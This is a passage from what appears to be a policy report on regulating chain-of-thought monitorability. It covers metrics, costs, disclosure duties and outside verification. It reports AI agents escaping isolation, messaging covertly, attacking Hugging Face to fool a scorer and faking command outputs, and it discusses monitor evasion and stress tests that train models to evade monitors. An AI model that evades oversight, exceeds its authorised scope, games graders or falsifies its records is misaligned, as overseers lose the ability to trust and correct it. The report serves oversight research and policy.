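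For a legislator, the most important finding may be that scores depend on the monitor as well as the model. OpenAI had several monitors read the reasoning of one model, GPT-5 Thinking, and the more capable monitors generally did better. A developer could therefore raise its score by using a better monitor, without changing the model. It could also run the tests at a higher reasoning setting than most customers use, since longer reasoning is easier to monitor. Either choice would be honest if the developer disclosed it, but would make a legal pass mark easy to meet.

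OpenAI also acknowledges that its tests may be unrealistic, that models may recognise when they are being tested, and that many kinds of behaviour remain untested. Scores become less reliable as models behave better, as happened in OpenAI's sandbagging test.

### Whether anyone can measure monitorability yet

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a monitor will catch a given kind of misbehaviour. The researchers tested four open models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families on problems too hard to solve without writing out their reasoning.

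One task was a difficult medical diagnosis. The researchers compared how often a model reached the right diagnosis with and without one fact about the patient, then checked whether its CoT mentioned that the fact had mattered. To make sure the model needed its CoT, they counted only cases in which it had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without one. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%, but the models' CoTs almost never mentioned this.

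This result weakens the case for relying on depth alone. A shallow model has to write to solve a hard problem, but it doesn't have to write down everything that affected its answer. In the diagnosis task, a model might need text to work through laboratory results, but factor in the patient's sex in a single step it doesn't write down. Bürger and colleagues distinguish between needing text for the task and needing it for the particular thing a monitor is looking for.

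They expect monitoring to work when the suspicious part of a task itself takes many consecutive steps of reasoning. This would cover the planned sabotage that worries overseers most. But they assume that nobody has trained the model to hide its reasoning, that the reasoning is legible, and that the model has little control over what it writes. Astra's greater control over its chain of thought makes the last assumption less safe. However, the experiments involved harmless tasks, and failing to mention an influence on a diagnosis is very different from concealing a plan.

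Bürger and colleagues also dispute part of OpenAI's scoring. To count false alarms, a tester needs to know which answers the hint did not influence, but a hint that fails to produce the expected answer may still have pushed the model towards a different one. Bürger and colleagues therefore leave false alarms out of their own score. They also exclude cases where the fact under test changes the answer too little to measure reliably. Excluding these cases is statistically sensible, but different models will respond to different facts, so two companies running the same test could be scored on different sets of questions.

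*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a small example of how unsettled expert opinion is. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing deployed AI models on a four-point scale of readiness, and a second person independently rated seven of them. They agreed on five and differed on two, including CoT monitorability, which the second rater placed one step further from ready. One disagreement isn't much evidence, but regulators would also have to judge how ready CoT monitorability is, with more at stake.

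### Faithfulness and legibility

A faithfulness score would measure how closely the written reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions that the model used it, or by changing the model's internal states and checking whether its reasoning and answer change. Both tests give some evidence, but neither can confirm that a whole chain of thought is faithful. For example, the reasoning may mention that the model used a hint but misdescribe how.

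Faithfulness and monitorability also don't always go together. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a model to look for security flaws in computer code. They then suppressed a pattern in its internal states that they had linked to identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was related to the model's actual computation.

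The monitor, a panel of three OpenAI models, still did badly. It saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer. The panel rated each analysis as "correct", "partly correct" or "incorrect", and chose the right label 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, all three judges accepted a technical claim that a human expert could see was wrong, namely that certain characters would make a program overrun its memory.

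In a second study, a monitor could tell which answers had changed after a prompt invoked an authority. But a simple check of the final answer alone did equally well, and seven methods of examining the model's internals failed to isolate the mechanism behind the changes. The monitor's success therefore didn't show that the reasoning was faithful. A carelessly drafted law could let a developer offer evidence of a monitor's accuracy in place of evidence of faithful reasoning, or the reverse.

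A developer could also submit a summary of the model's reasoning, which many companies show users instead of the original. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can drop the hesitations and corrections that a monitor needs, and may look more coherent than the original reasoning. Any legal test should specify the original text.

Legibility, or whether a reader can follow the text, is simpler, and a person or another model can rate it directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this check useful only as a basic precaution, because fluent text can leave out what matters. Researchers can make the test harder by having another model reword the reasoning and checking whether the original model still performs as well. If it does, it probably wasn't relying much on hidden meanings in the exact wording. But rewording can also remove useful words, and nobody knows how well future models will do on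 this test.

A legal minimum for legibility would be risky. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the chain of thought to resemble ordinary English, but tentatively rejected the idea because it would give developers an incentive to train the reasoning to look clean. A little of this training might stop harmless drift away from ordinary English, but tidier text would raise a legibility score even if it hid the model's real reasoning.

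Such training probably does more damage when it conflicts with the model's other rewards. For example, a penalty for mentioning cheating creates a conflict if the model can still earn a reward by cheating. Rewarding the model for writing in English need not stop it from saying that it intends to cheat.

Rewards for the answer can also make the CoT harder to monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a loss of monitorability caused by misspecified rewards, which don't match what the developer wants. It also lists accidental causes, such as grading software that receives the CoT when it should receive only the answer. A rule against penalising the CoT would not cover a badly designed reward for the answer, even though the resulting CoT might be just as misleading.

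### Which measures could bear a legal duty

Opaque serial depth is the only one of these measures that a binding legal requirement could use now. A statute could require developers to calculate it before a large training run, using a prescribed method and a named public model for comparison. An inspector with access to the design could repeat the calculation. Depending on the result, the law could then require a review before training begins or limit the depth.

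Applying the law would still take some judgement. A developer with a design like DeepSeek's should be able to argue that a long chain of trivial calculations doesn't matter, and Sheffield and colleagues think it could make that case by disclosing only how much computation and how many learned parameters the chain involves. An inspector would also have to decide whether an unusual kind of text counts as readable. Regulators in other industries make harder judgements than these, but they would need technical staff to make these ones.

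No-CoT capability and monitorability evaluations are reliable enough for a law to require developers to report the results, but not for it to set a pass mark. The scores depend too much on the developer's choices, so a pass mark would reward whichever developer made the choices that most favoured its own score. A regulator could still enforce a reporting duty strictly by penalising companies for publishing false or selective results, but not for low scores.

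The report would have to include the choices behind each score: which monitor the developer used, how much reasoning it allowed, how it prepared the model for the test without chain-of-thought reasoning, and how many cases it discarded. Davies and Bearman would set five indicators that developers must disclose but leave the testing method open so that it can improve. Companies using different methods would still be hard to compare. A regulator could reduce this problem by also requiring every developer to run a small common set of tests with the same monitor.

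It is too early for the law to require even a standard score for the faithfulness of a model's reasoning. But if a developer relies on faithfulness to argue that a model is safe, the law could require the developer to show its evidence. Li and colleagues suggest labelling each step of such an argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. A developer that had shown only that its monitor caught hints would have to label faithfulness as assumed.

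The same reports should include legibility scores, but the law should not set a minimum score. Inspectors should also be able to read samples of the original reasoning, since a falling score might mean that the text has become unreadable or only that the model has started using more abbreviations.

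## Estimating what monitorability costs and what it is worth

Even with a good way to measure monitorability, lawmakers would have to decide whether it is worth what developers give up to keep it. This sacrifice is usually called the monitorability tax, but definitions differ. Delaney and colleagues (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025) weigh everything the developer gives up against the benefit to society. OpenAI mostly means the extra computing needed to run a more monitorable model, though it also applies the term to a small loss of capability. If monitoring prevented a disaster, a tax that is high by OpenAI's definition could be low by the other. It is clearer to work out first what the developer gives up, in money or performance, and then what society gains.

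To keep a model monitorable, a developer might use more computing power on each answer, forgo the savings from opaque recurrence and other latent reasoning, or give up training methods that damage the chain of thought (CoT). Each of these needs a separate estimate because a law could impose one without the others. For example, a limit on opaque recurrence would not require longer reasoning.

### Paying for longer reasoning

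The best evidence on computing costs comes from an experiment that OpenAI published with its evaluation suite in December 2025. OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied roughly a hundredfold, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning in maths, science and coding. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model writes before answering, and compared models that performed about equally well.

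OpenAI found that developers could often replace a large model running at low reasoning effort with a smaller one running at higher effort and get similar results. The smaller model was also easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

In an invented example, a large model uses 10 units of compute per token and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000 units. A smaller model uses 2 units per token but needs 6,000 tokens, for a total of 12,000 units, or 20% more. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year running its models, 20% more compute would cost an extra $2 billion.

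OpenAI's comparison also left out the longer wait customers might face for answers. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model did not fit the pattern, possibly by chance. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the training, so the tradeoff could be worse on unfamiliar work. The swap also works only when a smaller model can match a larger one by reasoning for longer, so it isn't available to a customer who needs the largest model at its highest effort.

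Developers also have to pay to read the reasoning. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was putting "significantly more compute resources" into CoT monitoring. This is a cost of using readable reasoning, and a developer would not save it by keeping a monitorable architecture and leaving the text unread.

### What looping could save

In 2025 Korbak and colleagues pointed to two early designs that could limit what overseers see: a recurrent-depth model by Geiping and colleagues, and Coconut, by Hao and colleagues. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes Coconut as the closest latent equivalent of a written chain of thought. Research in 2026 has given a better idea of what such designs could save.

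The clearest benefit of looping is lower memory use. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares an ordinary 20-layer model with versions that keep the first two and last two layers but loop a smaller block in the middle. The looped versions have about 61% of the ordinary model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) when eight middle layers run twice, 41% when four run four times, and 31% when two run eight times. They still run 20 layers for each token, plus a little extra computation at the start of each loop, so they need less memory but no less computation.

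Researchers disagree about whether looping also saves computation. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) fits a formula to experimental results and concludes that, at equal compute, an ordinary model outperforms a fully trained looped one. Suppose a model has 1 billion parameters that it uses once and 2 billion that it loops through four times. Training it on a given amount of text takes about as much compute as training an ordinary model with 1 + (4 × 2) = 9 billion parameters. But according to the formula, it performs like an ordinary model with fewer than 9 billion, because four passes through the same layers improve performance less than one pass through four different sets of layers. A developer with plenty of memory should therefore build the ordinary model.

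*Parcae* (2026) reports that looping improved scores at equal compute in models with 140 million and 370 million parameters. This is compatible with the formula, because the ordinary models in that comparison had to keep the same number of parameters, so extra compute could go only toward more training text. Adding more loops after training brought diminishing returns.

*SMELT* (2026) is harder to reconcile with it. The study compared looped and ordinary versions of mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, at equal compute. At 200 million parameters, a 12-layer model that ran half its layers twice did better on all three measures.

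*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a similar conflict in earlier work. One team found that, at equal depth, more looping made performance strictly worse once developers could choose the best model size and amount of data. Another found that looped mixture-of-experts models saved compute, and saved more at larger scales, but its design and data were proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

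Lawmakers would want a ratio like the one in *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), which estimates how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a looped model's score, then divides that by the compute the looped model used. A ratio of 1.2 would mean that reaching the same score without looping takes 20% more compute. However, the estimate is based on ordinary models with only 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and it covers only training. A popular model may use far more compute to run than to train.

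### What latent reasoning could save

Replacing written reasoning altogether could save more, but until recently it performed badly in larger models. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), no earlier method of latent (unwritten) reasoning matched written reasoning in maths beyond 1 billion parameters, and the gap widened as models grew. The paper's method, LOTUS, roughly closed the gap in a 3-billion-parameter model on a standard set of school maths problems. It cut thinking time by a factor of 2.5 compared with reasoning written as equations, and 6.9 compared with ordinary language.

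*LaTER* (2026) combines the two approaches. The model explores a problem in latent states, then switches to text to check its work and write the answer. With no extra training, Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, used 16% to 32% fewer tokens this way on several benchmarks. Its accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 70.0% to 73.3%, equivalent to one more correct answer out of 30. After training for the method, the model reached 80.0% and used 33% fewer tokens than with ordinary written reasoning.

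A partial design like this could tempt developers because it saves money and still leaves some reasoning to read. But the latent reasoning comes first, when the model is deciding how to approach the problem. If the model considered cheating at that stage and either rejected it or settled on it, a monitor might see only a tidy account of the later steps.

Qwen3-14B is the largest model of published size in these experiments, and it is small by frontier standards. Experiments on small models can show that a method works at all, and a method that fails at 3 billion parameters is unlikely to work at a much larger size. But these experiments are much less useful for predicting how much a frontier developer would save, because the results conflict on whether the advantage grows or shrinks with scale. OpenAI's reported use of limited looping in Astra suggests that it saw some benefit, but nobody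 outside the company knows how much.

### Giving up training methods

One drawback of keeping a model monitorable is that cheating may go unpunished if it shows up only in the model's reasoning. Korbak and the Frontier Model Forum warn against rewarding or penalising a model for what its reasoning says. A developer that follows this advice can still penalise bad actions.

Limits on how long a model may reason save money, but they also put monitorability at risk. OpenAI notes that they give models an incentive to reason less, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Longer answers account for part of the cost of avoiding such limits, so an estimate that adds the cost of longer answers to the cost of avoiding limits would count some of the money twice.

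The remaining burden is hard to express in money. Bad behaviour might take longer to train away, or the product might be slightly less pleasant to use. Developers could measure these effects by training similar models with and without the forbidden methods, but this would be expensive at frontier scale.

### What the Hugging Face records revealed

The benefits of monitorability are easier to see in a real incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,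 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought.

The CoTs were especially useful for understanding motive. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Their reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents. Without the CoTs, an investigator might reasonably have guessed that the agents wanted the test's answers, since Hugging Face hosts datasets. A developer that knew only about the break-in might have secured the answers better and kept giving its agents impossible tasks.

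The record of the agents' actions was also less reliable than usual, because some agents had tampered with it. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands or results, though all the cases METR found were small tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent noted in its reasoning that the fake had worked.

Agents put a lot of effort into faking their actions but did not appear to try to alter their CoTs. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the CoT, so the agents had never learned to account for a scorer reading it. If this guess is right, OpenAI gave up a training method but gained something valuable, CoTs that the agents had not learned to alter.

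OpenAI also used old CoTs to trace the behaviour back to training. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said that agents had learned, in rare cases, to contact one another through improvised channels, and that training had reinforced this. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind rose sharply. Agents also increasingly probed systems outside the task. OpenAI could therefore address a problem in training as well as the security hole that the agents had used.

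METR relied heavily on the messages that the agents had sent one another as well as on the CoTs, so its findings can't be credited to the CoTs alone. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, although routine monitoring should cost much less than reconstructing a complicated attack. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that they had been deceptive.

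### Whether monitoring would have stopped the attack

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. At the time, its monitoring focused on internal coding, not on research work such as these tests. The agents' reasoning was readable, but nobody read it in time, and a law that only kept reasoning readable would not have fixed that problem.

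The claim is plausible, but no independent party has confirmed it. OpenAI revised the system after the attack, when it already knew what to look for, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded any assessment of the company's safeguards.

Someone also has to act on an alert. On 27 June a conventional security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the software store as a message board. They let the test continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised system offline, but it resumed cyber evaluations two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI now has a rule that may matter as much as the monitor. The company expects its teams to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can establish within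 30 minutes that the alerts are false.

Other safeguards might have worked as well. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a system for reviewing agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Its usual software and instructions for coding agents could also cut the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. CoT monitoring should be valued only for catching what these defences would have missed, and that amount can't be estimated from one incident.

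Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that CoT monitoring offers much practical protection. He argues that spotting a problem in one transcript is very different from running a useful alarm across millions. For example, a monitor that wrongly flagged one run in a thousand would raise 1,000 false alarms in a million runs. OpenAI's claim that its monitor would have flagged this attack in time partly answers him, but a full answer would also need to include how many false alarms the monitor would have raised.

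Monitorability may be worth much more as protection against sabotage that has not happened yet. Developers' arguments that their models are safe to use rely heavily on the claim that the models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. An online essay, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, points out that this claim currently depends on CoT monitoring, because models still struggle to plan such sabotage without writing down the details. A developer that could no longer read its models' reasoning would need another argument for safety, and might need expensive new safeguards to support it.

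### What outsiders can't yet estimate

Nobody outside the leading laboratories can say how much looping or latent reasoning would save in a frontier model, because the answer depends on private experiments and each company's cost of serving customers. Redwood Research has asked developers to explain how they trade performance against monitorability, and to reveal roughly what share of their research computing and staff goes into architectures that could hide more reasoning. Those shares would not measure how much developers give up by keeping models monitorable, but a large share would suggest that a company expects a large payoff from these architectures.

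Outsiders also lack the figures needed to estimate what monitoring is worth: how often it catches something that other safeguards miss, how many of those catches prevent harm, and how much staff time is spent on false alarms. OpenAI's published comparison of Astra and Sol gives the number of serious flags in one set of replayed coding tasks, but that number doesn't measure how much harm monitoring prevents.

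Even the laboratories can't reliably quantify the rarest and worst outcomes, so the most anyone can do is work out the conditions under which monitorability would be worth its cost. If preserving it cost $2 billion a year, it would break even by cutting the annual chance of a $200 billion disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost $2 trillion, a cut of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

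The cost may also depend on when a developer has to comply. Redwood Research points out that stopping work on an unmonitorable architecture is cheaper early in development. A company that had already built its main products on one might have to train replacements, so an estimate made today could be too low for a law that takes effect several years from now.

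## Requiring disclosure and checking it

The least intrusive monitorability law would let developers build what they like and only require them to report on it. The reports could also provide some of the missing figures on what monitorability costs. Davies and Bearman expect the extra reporting to be fairly cheap because developers already publish system cards. Their proposal and one from Redwood Research are detailed enough to draft a law from, although both were written for companies.

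### What Redwood Research wants companies to report

Redwood Research published its proposal on 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI released Astra. It asks companies to report regularly on their architectures, with opaque serial depth (the longest run of computation without a readable step) as the main measure. Each company would give the approximate depth of its deepest model in more than trivial use, and of the models its staff use most. It would also publish its method and apply it to open models, so that any shortcut in the method that lowered the company's own figures would also lower the open models' figures.

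Measuring depth can miss some hidden communication, because one AI agent can pass part of its stored internal state to another without using text or adding much depth. Redwood therefore wants companies to say whether their agents exchange internal states or keep shared memories in that form.

Companies would also share what they know about how architecture and training affect monitorability, ideally including the results of stress tests. In one such test, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and the tester counts how often it completes the side task without a chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor catching it. The tester might first tell the model to avoid the monitor, then search for a more effective prompt, then train the model to evade it. Some training is necessary because a model might deliberately do badly on the test.

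Redwood proposes that researchers also study misbehaviour in real use. They would check whether the chain of thought spelled out the decision and the plan, and look for the largest reasoning step that the model left out. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check whether the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and publish their findings.

Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that allow much more latent reasoning. It would explain how it identifies such architectures, what evidence would convince it that one did not reduce monitorability, and how it trades monitorability against performance. A legislator could also require each company to state a limit on how far monitorability may decline, which OpenAI's promise after Astra left out.

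### The five indicators

Davies and Bearman's proposal, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is mainly about what developers should report about a model. They argue that CoT monitoring works only if five conditions hold. The model must need its CoT for complex reasoning, people must be able to read the CoT, it must reflect the model's actual computation, a monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the CoT must reveal something that watching the model's actions does not.

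They collected 21 candidate measures and scored each from 1 to 5 on five criteria: how informative it is, whether a method exists, whether an outsider could verify the result, how easily a developer could collect it, and how likely developers were to adopt it. They then picked the best candidates for each condition, rather than those with the highest scores overall, and consulted roughly ten researchers.

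| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw CoTs and relevant architecture specifications, for qualified outsiders | 22 for CoTs, 17 for specifications |
| Naturalness | A rating of how easily a person can follow the CoT, from 0 to 4 | 18 |
| Faithfulness | Results from three kinds of test | 19 to 20 |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor | 19 |
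| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the CoT than with actions alone | 16 |

How likely developers are to agree matters less for a law than for a pledge. Removing that criterion would not change the selection, though uplift would still tie with a less direct measure, the computing power used per token of reasoning. The exact scores are less reliable. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that they defined only the ends of each scale, and that two people assigned the scores without independent raters.

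A legislator might also want some of the rejected candidates. Real incidents in which a model got past a monitor scored 18, one point below detection, and would be the most direct evidence that monitoring had failed. Training pressure on the chain of thought scored only 12, despite full marks for informativeness, because outsiders can't verify it and companies guard the details. A regulator with the power to demand training records could check it.

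Davies and Bearman audited system cards and research up to mid-October 2026 and gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same marks, with full disclosure of uplift and partial disclosure of the other four indicators. "Partial" usually meant that a company covered only one subject or method, published the result outside its system card, or gave only summaries. They conclude that companies could feasibly report all five indicators, because at least one company has reported each. The evidence for this is strongest for uplift, since the audit shows only that companies can report something about the other four.

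### Which models, and how often

Redwood's proposal covers near-frontier models, meaning all of a company's general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models were six months earlier. If the best public model in January scored 150 on a capability index, for example, a July report would cover every such model the company had that scored 150 or more, including unreleased ones. The threshold would rise as models improved, without any change to the law.

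The EU's AI Act instead sets its threshold by the computing power used in training. That is easier to check, but Ansari describes several ways to build a highly capable model below such a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model or giving a model more computing power when it answers. Under a capability threshold, a developer has to test a prototype to learn whether the duty applies, and could put off the test. A statute could cover any model that crosses either threshold.

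The case for including internal prototypes is strong. The institute that published Delaney and colleagues' report says the most advanced systems stay inside companies for months before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. Redwood adds that outsiders need results from prototypes to understand how architecture affects monitorability. But companies try many designs that never become products, and reporting on all of them would burden the companies and expose their research plans. Redwood's capability threshold should exclude most small experiments, and a law could let companies report the remaining prototypes only to the regulator.

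Redwood suggests reporting about every six months, while Davies and Bearman suggest every quarter or with each release. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra only eight weeks apart, so a half-yearly report could easily have come months after the decline between the two models. But a report on release day is too late to influence the design, because the developer has already paid to train the model. A sensible schedule would combine regular reports with extra ones when something important changes.

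Redwood would consider an extra review whenever a new architecture or training method produced a near-frontier model with significantly greater depth, or when a company found a new kind of technique for increasing depth. A statute would have to define "significantly" with a number. A trigger based only on depth might also have missed Astra, so a drafter should add triggers for a sharp fall in monitors' performance and a large increase in what a model can do without a chain of thought, both of which did appear in Astra.

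The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers publish monitorability results "as appropriate" once standard evaluations exist. Agreeing on standards might take years, and developers would have little reason to hurry if a law took effect only afterward. A law could instead require the best available tests now and let a regulator update the list.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

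Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this information. Rivals could use raw CoTs to train their own models, and CoTs sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore show them only to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and embedded evaluators. Drawing on both proposals, a statute could divide the information like this:

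| Subject | Public report | Regulator or approved verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Depth as a multiple of an open model's | The calculation and, if necessary, the specifications |
| Reasoning | Legibility and faithfulness scores | Raw CoTs |
| Monitoring | Detection and uplift, with the test methods | Unredacted experiments |
| Prototypes | The range of depths across all of them | Figures for each prototype |
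| Company policy | The full policy and every change to it | Evidence that the company followed it |

Even a single depth figure could help rivals. If the depth of a leading company's models suddenly tripled, rivals would learn that it had found a deeper architecture worth using, and might copy it. Disclosure could then speed up the race it was meant to slow. Publishing broad ranges, such as "between two and five times the depth of Gemma 3 27B", would reveal less. Redwood accepts that companies would lose some intellectual property under its proposal, but thinks the public interest in seeing these tradeoffs is strong enough to justify it.

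### Interviews and whistleblowers

Redwood thinks an outside group could verify a company's depth figures without seeing its architectures. The verifier would interview employees, who would also have a way to report false figures. To get a false figure past the verifier, a company would need several engineers who worked on the model to give the same false answer, and everyone else who knew the truth to stay quiet.

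This works only if employees feel safe talking to the verifier, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers suggests that some may not. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company was investigating a leak about its architectures. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood's proposal, as the suspected leaker and asked to see their private messages. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters, and the three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups.

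OpenAI stands by the dismissals, saying in a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that its investigation found a breach beyond what the researchers described. A statute can't settle that dispute, but it could prevent similar ones. Korbak wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. A law could specify which topics employees may discuss with a verifier and through which channels, and forbid companies from punishing them for doing so.

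OpenAI's November agreement with outside assessors shows how a company can weaken interviews without banning them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research may talk freely only to OpenAI-approved employees. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would deter most whistleblowers. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

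Publishing what employees say is also difficult. Under the terms Apollo announced, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from staff discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks, but also lets it keep an accurate remark out of a report when Apollo has no other evidence. A statute could instead require the company to respond to the verifier's account within a fixed time, and let the verifier publish both the account and the response.

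### Reading the raw reasoning

A verifier can't learn from interviews whether a model's CoT is legible or whether monitors catch what a company says they catch. The verifier needs the raw CoTs to repeat the company's tests. With that access, the verifier can also notice early if a model stops writing out its reasoning altogether. METR had this access under agreed terms in a pilot assessment of several developers' internal models.

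A verifier can also check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. Anthropic gave METR non-public material on whether its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR publicly concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. A second case is closer to monitorability. OpenAI studied the effects of accidentally grading chains of thought during training, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. These reviews show that outside reviewers can do this work, at least when a company chooses to cooperate.

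### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could use all of these methods and follow a model through training. Anthropic has gone furthest in embedding evaluators. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. The evaluators can't access model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information.

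OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code and technical documentation, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which might reveal an argument about a risky architecture.

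Apollo will spend four months examining, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards, which is a direct test of monitorability. But as thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A broken promise about architecture could therefore go unnoticed.

A pilot at OpenAI in July and August shows why the terms of publication matter. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the company's monitoring of its agents, and found several vulnerabilities. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting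 its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. A statute could guarantee verifiers the right to disclose that a report was redacted and to return to check repairs.

### Whether a verifier must see the architecture

Redwood and IAPS disagree about how much a verifier needs to know. Redwood thinks interviews and a whistleblowing process could be enough. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Davies and Bearman asked only for access to CoTs and four other indicators. They added architecture specifications in the November version, explaining that a model with a looped architecture may still write a CoT while relying on it less, so the presence of a CoT could be falsely reassuring.

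Anthropic objects because of the risk of leaks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company is particularly worried because evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic makes exceptions only after internal approval, so it decides when a verifier needs to see a design that might reflect badly on it.

Companies could accept Redwood's approach sooner, and it should catch a plain lie about whether a model loops. It is weaker when people disagree honestly. Calculating depth takes some judgement, so engineers could sincerely repeat a figure based on a bad judgement, and few of them may know the whole design. Interviews also would not easily resolve whether looping contributed to Astra's decline, because that may require comparing models with different architectures.

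If the law only requires companies to report, inspectors could reasonably start with interviews, with the right to inspect specifications if accounts conflict or a trigger applies. If the law capped depth, companies would have much more to gain from reporting a low figure, so inspectors should see the design from the beginning.

Government inspectors would reduce the risk of leaks to rivals because they would not also work for competing companies. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. The comparison fits public inspectors better, because bank examiners don't depend on the bank's permission. Governments would need to hire people with the right skills, and Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start building this capacity now, whatever monitorability turns out to cost.

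Technology might also narrow the disagreement. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini without seeing its weights or letting Google see the test questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that both parties approved the code, then put the encrypted weights and questions into a sealed computing environment. In principle, a similar arrangement could run Google DeepMind's depth calculator on a secret design and release only the result. The verifier would still need proof that the design belonged to the model the company was using.

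These checks would work best on companies that mostly cooperate. Ansari finds that methods of governing deployed models, including CoT monitorability, are much less ready for use against a deployer that tries to defeat them. Inspectors could catch a company that exaggerates its scores, but they would struggle to find a model it had hidden from them.

### How disclosure can fail

A developer can mislead people with accurate results by choosing its tests carefully. It might report how often a model evades a monitor after a simple instruction, but not how often it does so after training. Leaving the choice of tests open, as Davies and Bearman propose, makes it harder to optimise for a particular test but lets companies pick the ones that suit them. It would help to require companies to list every monitorability test they ran, including abandoned ones, and to let the verifier choose some of the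 tests after the developer has finished the model.

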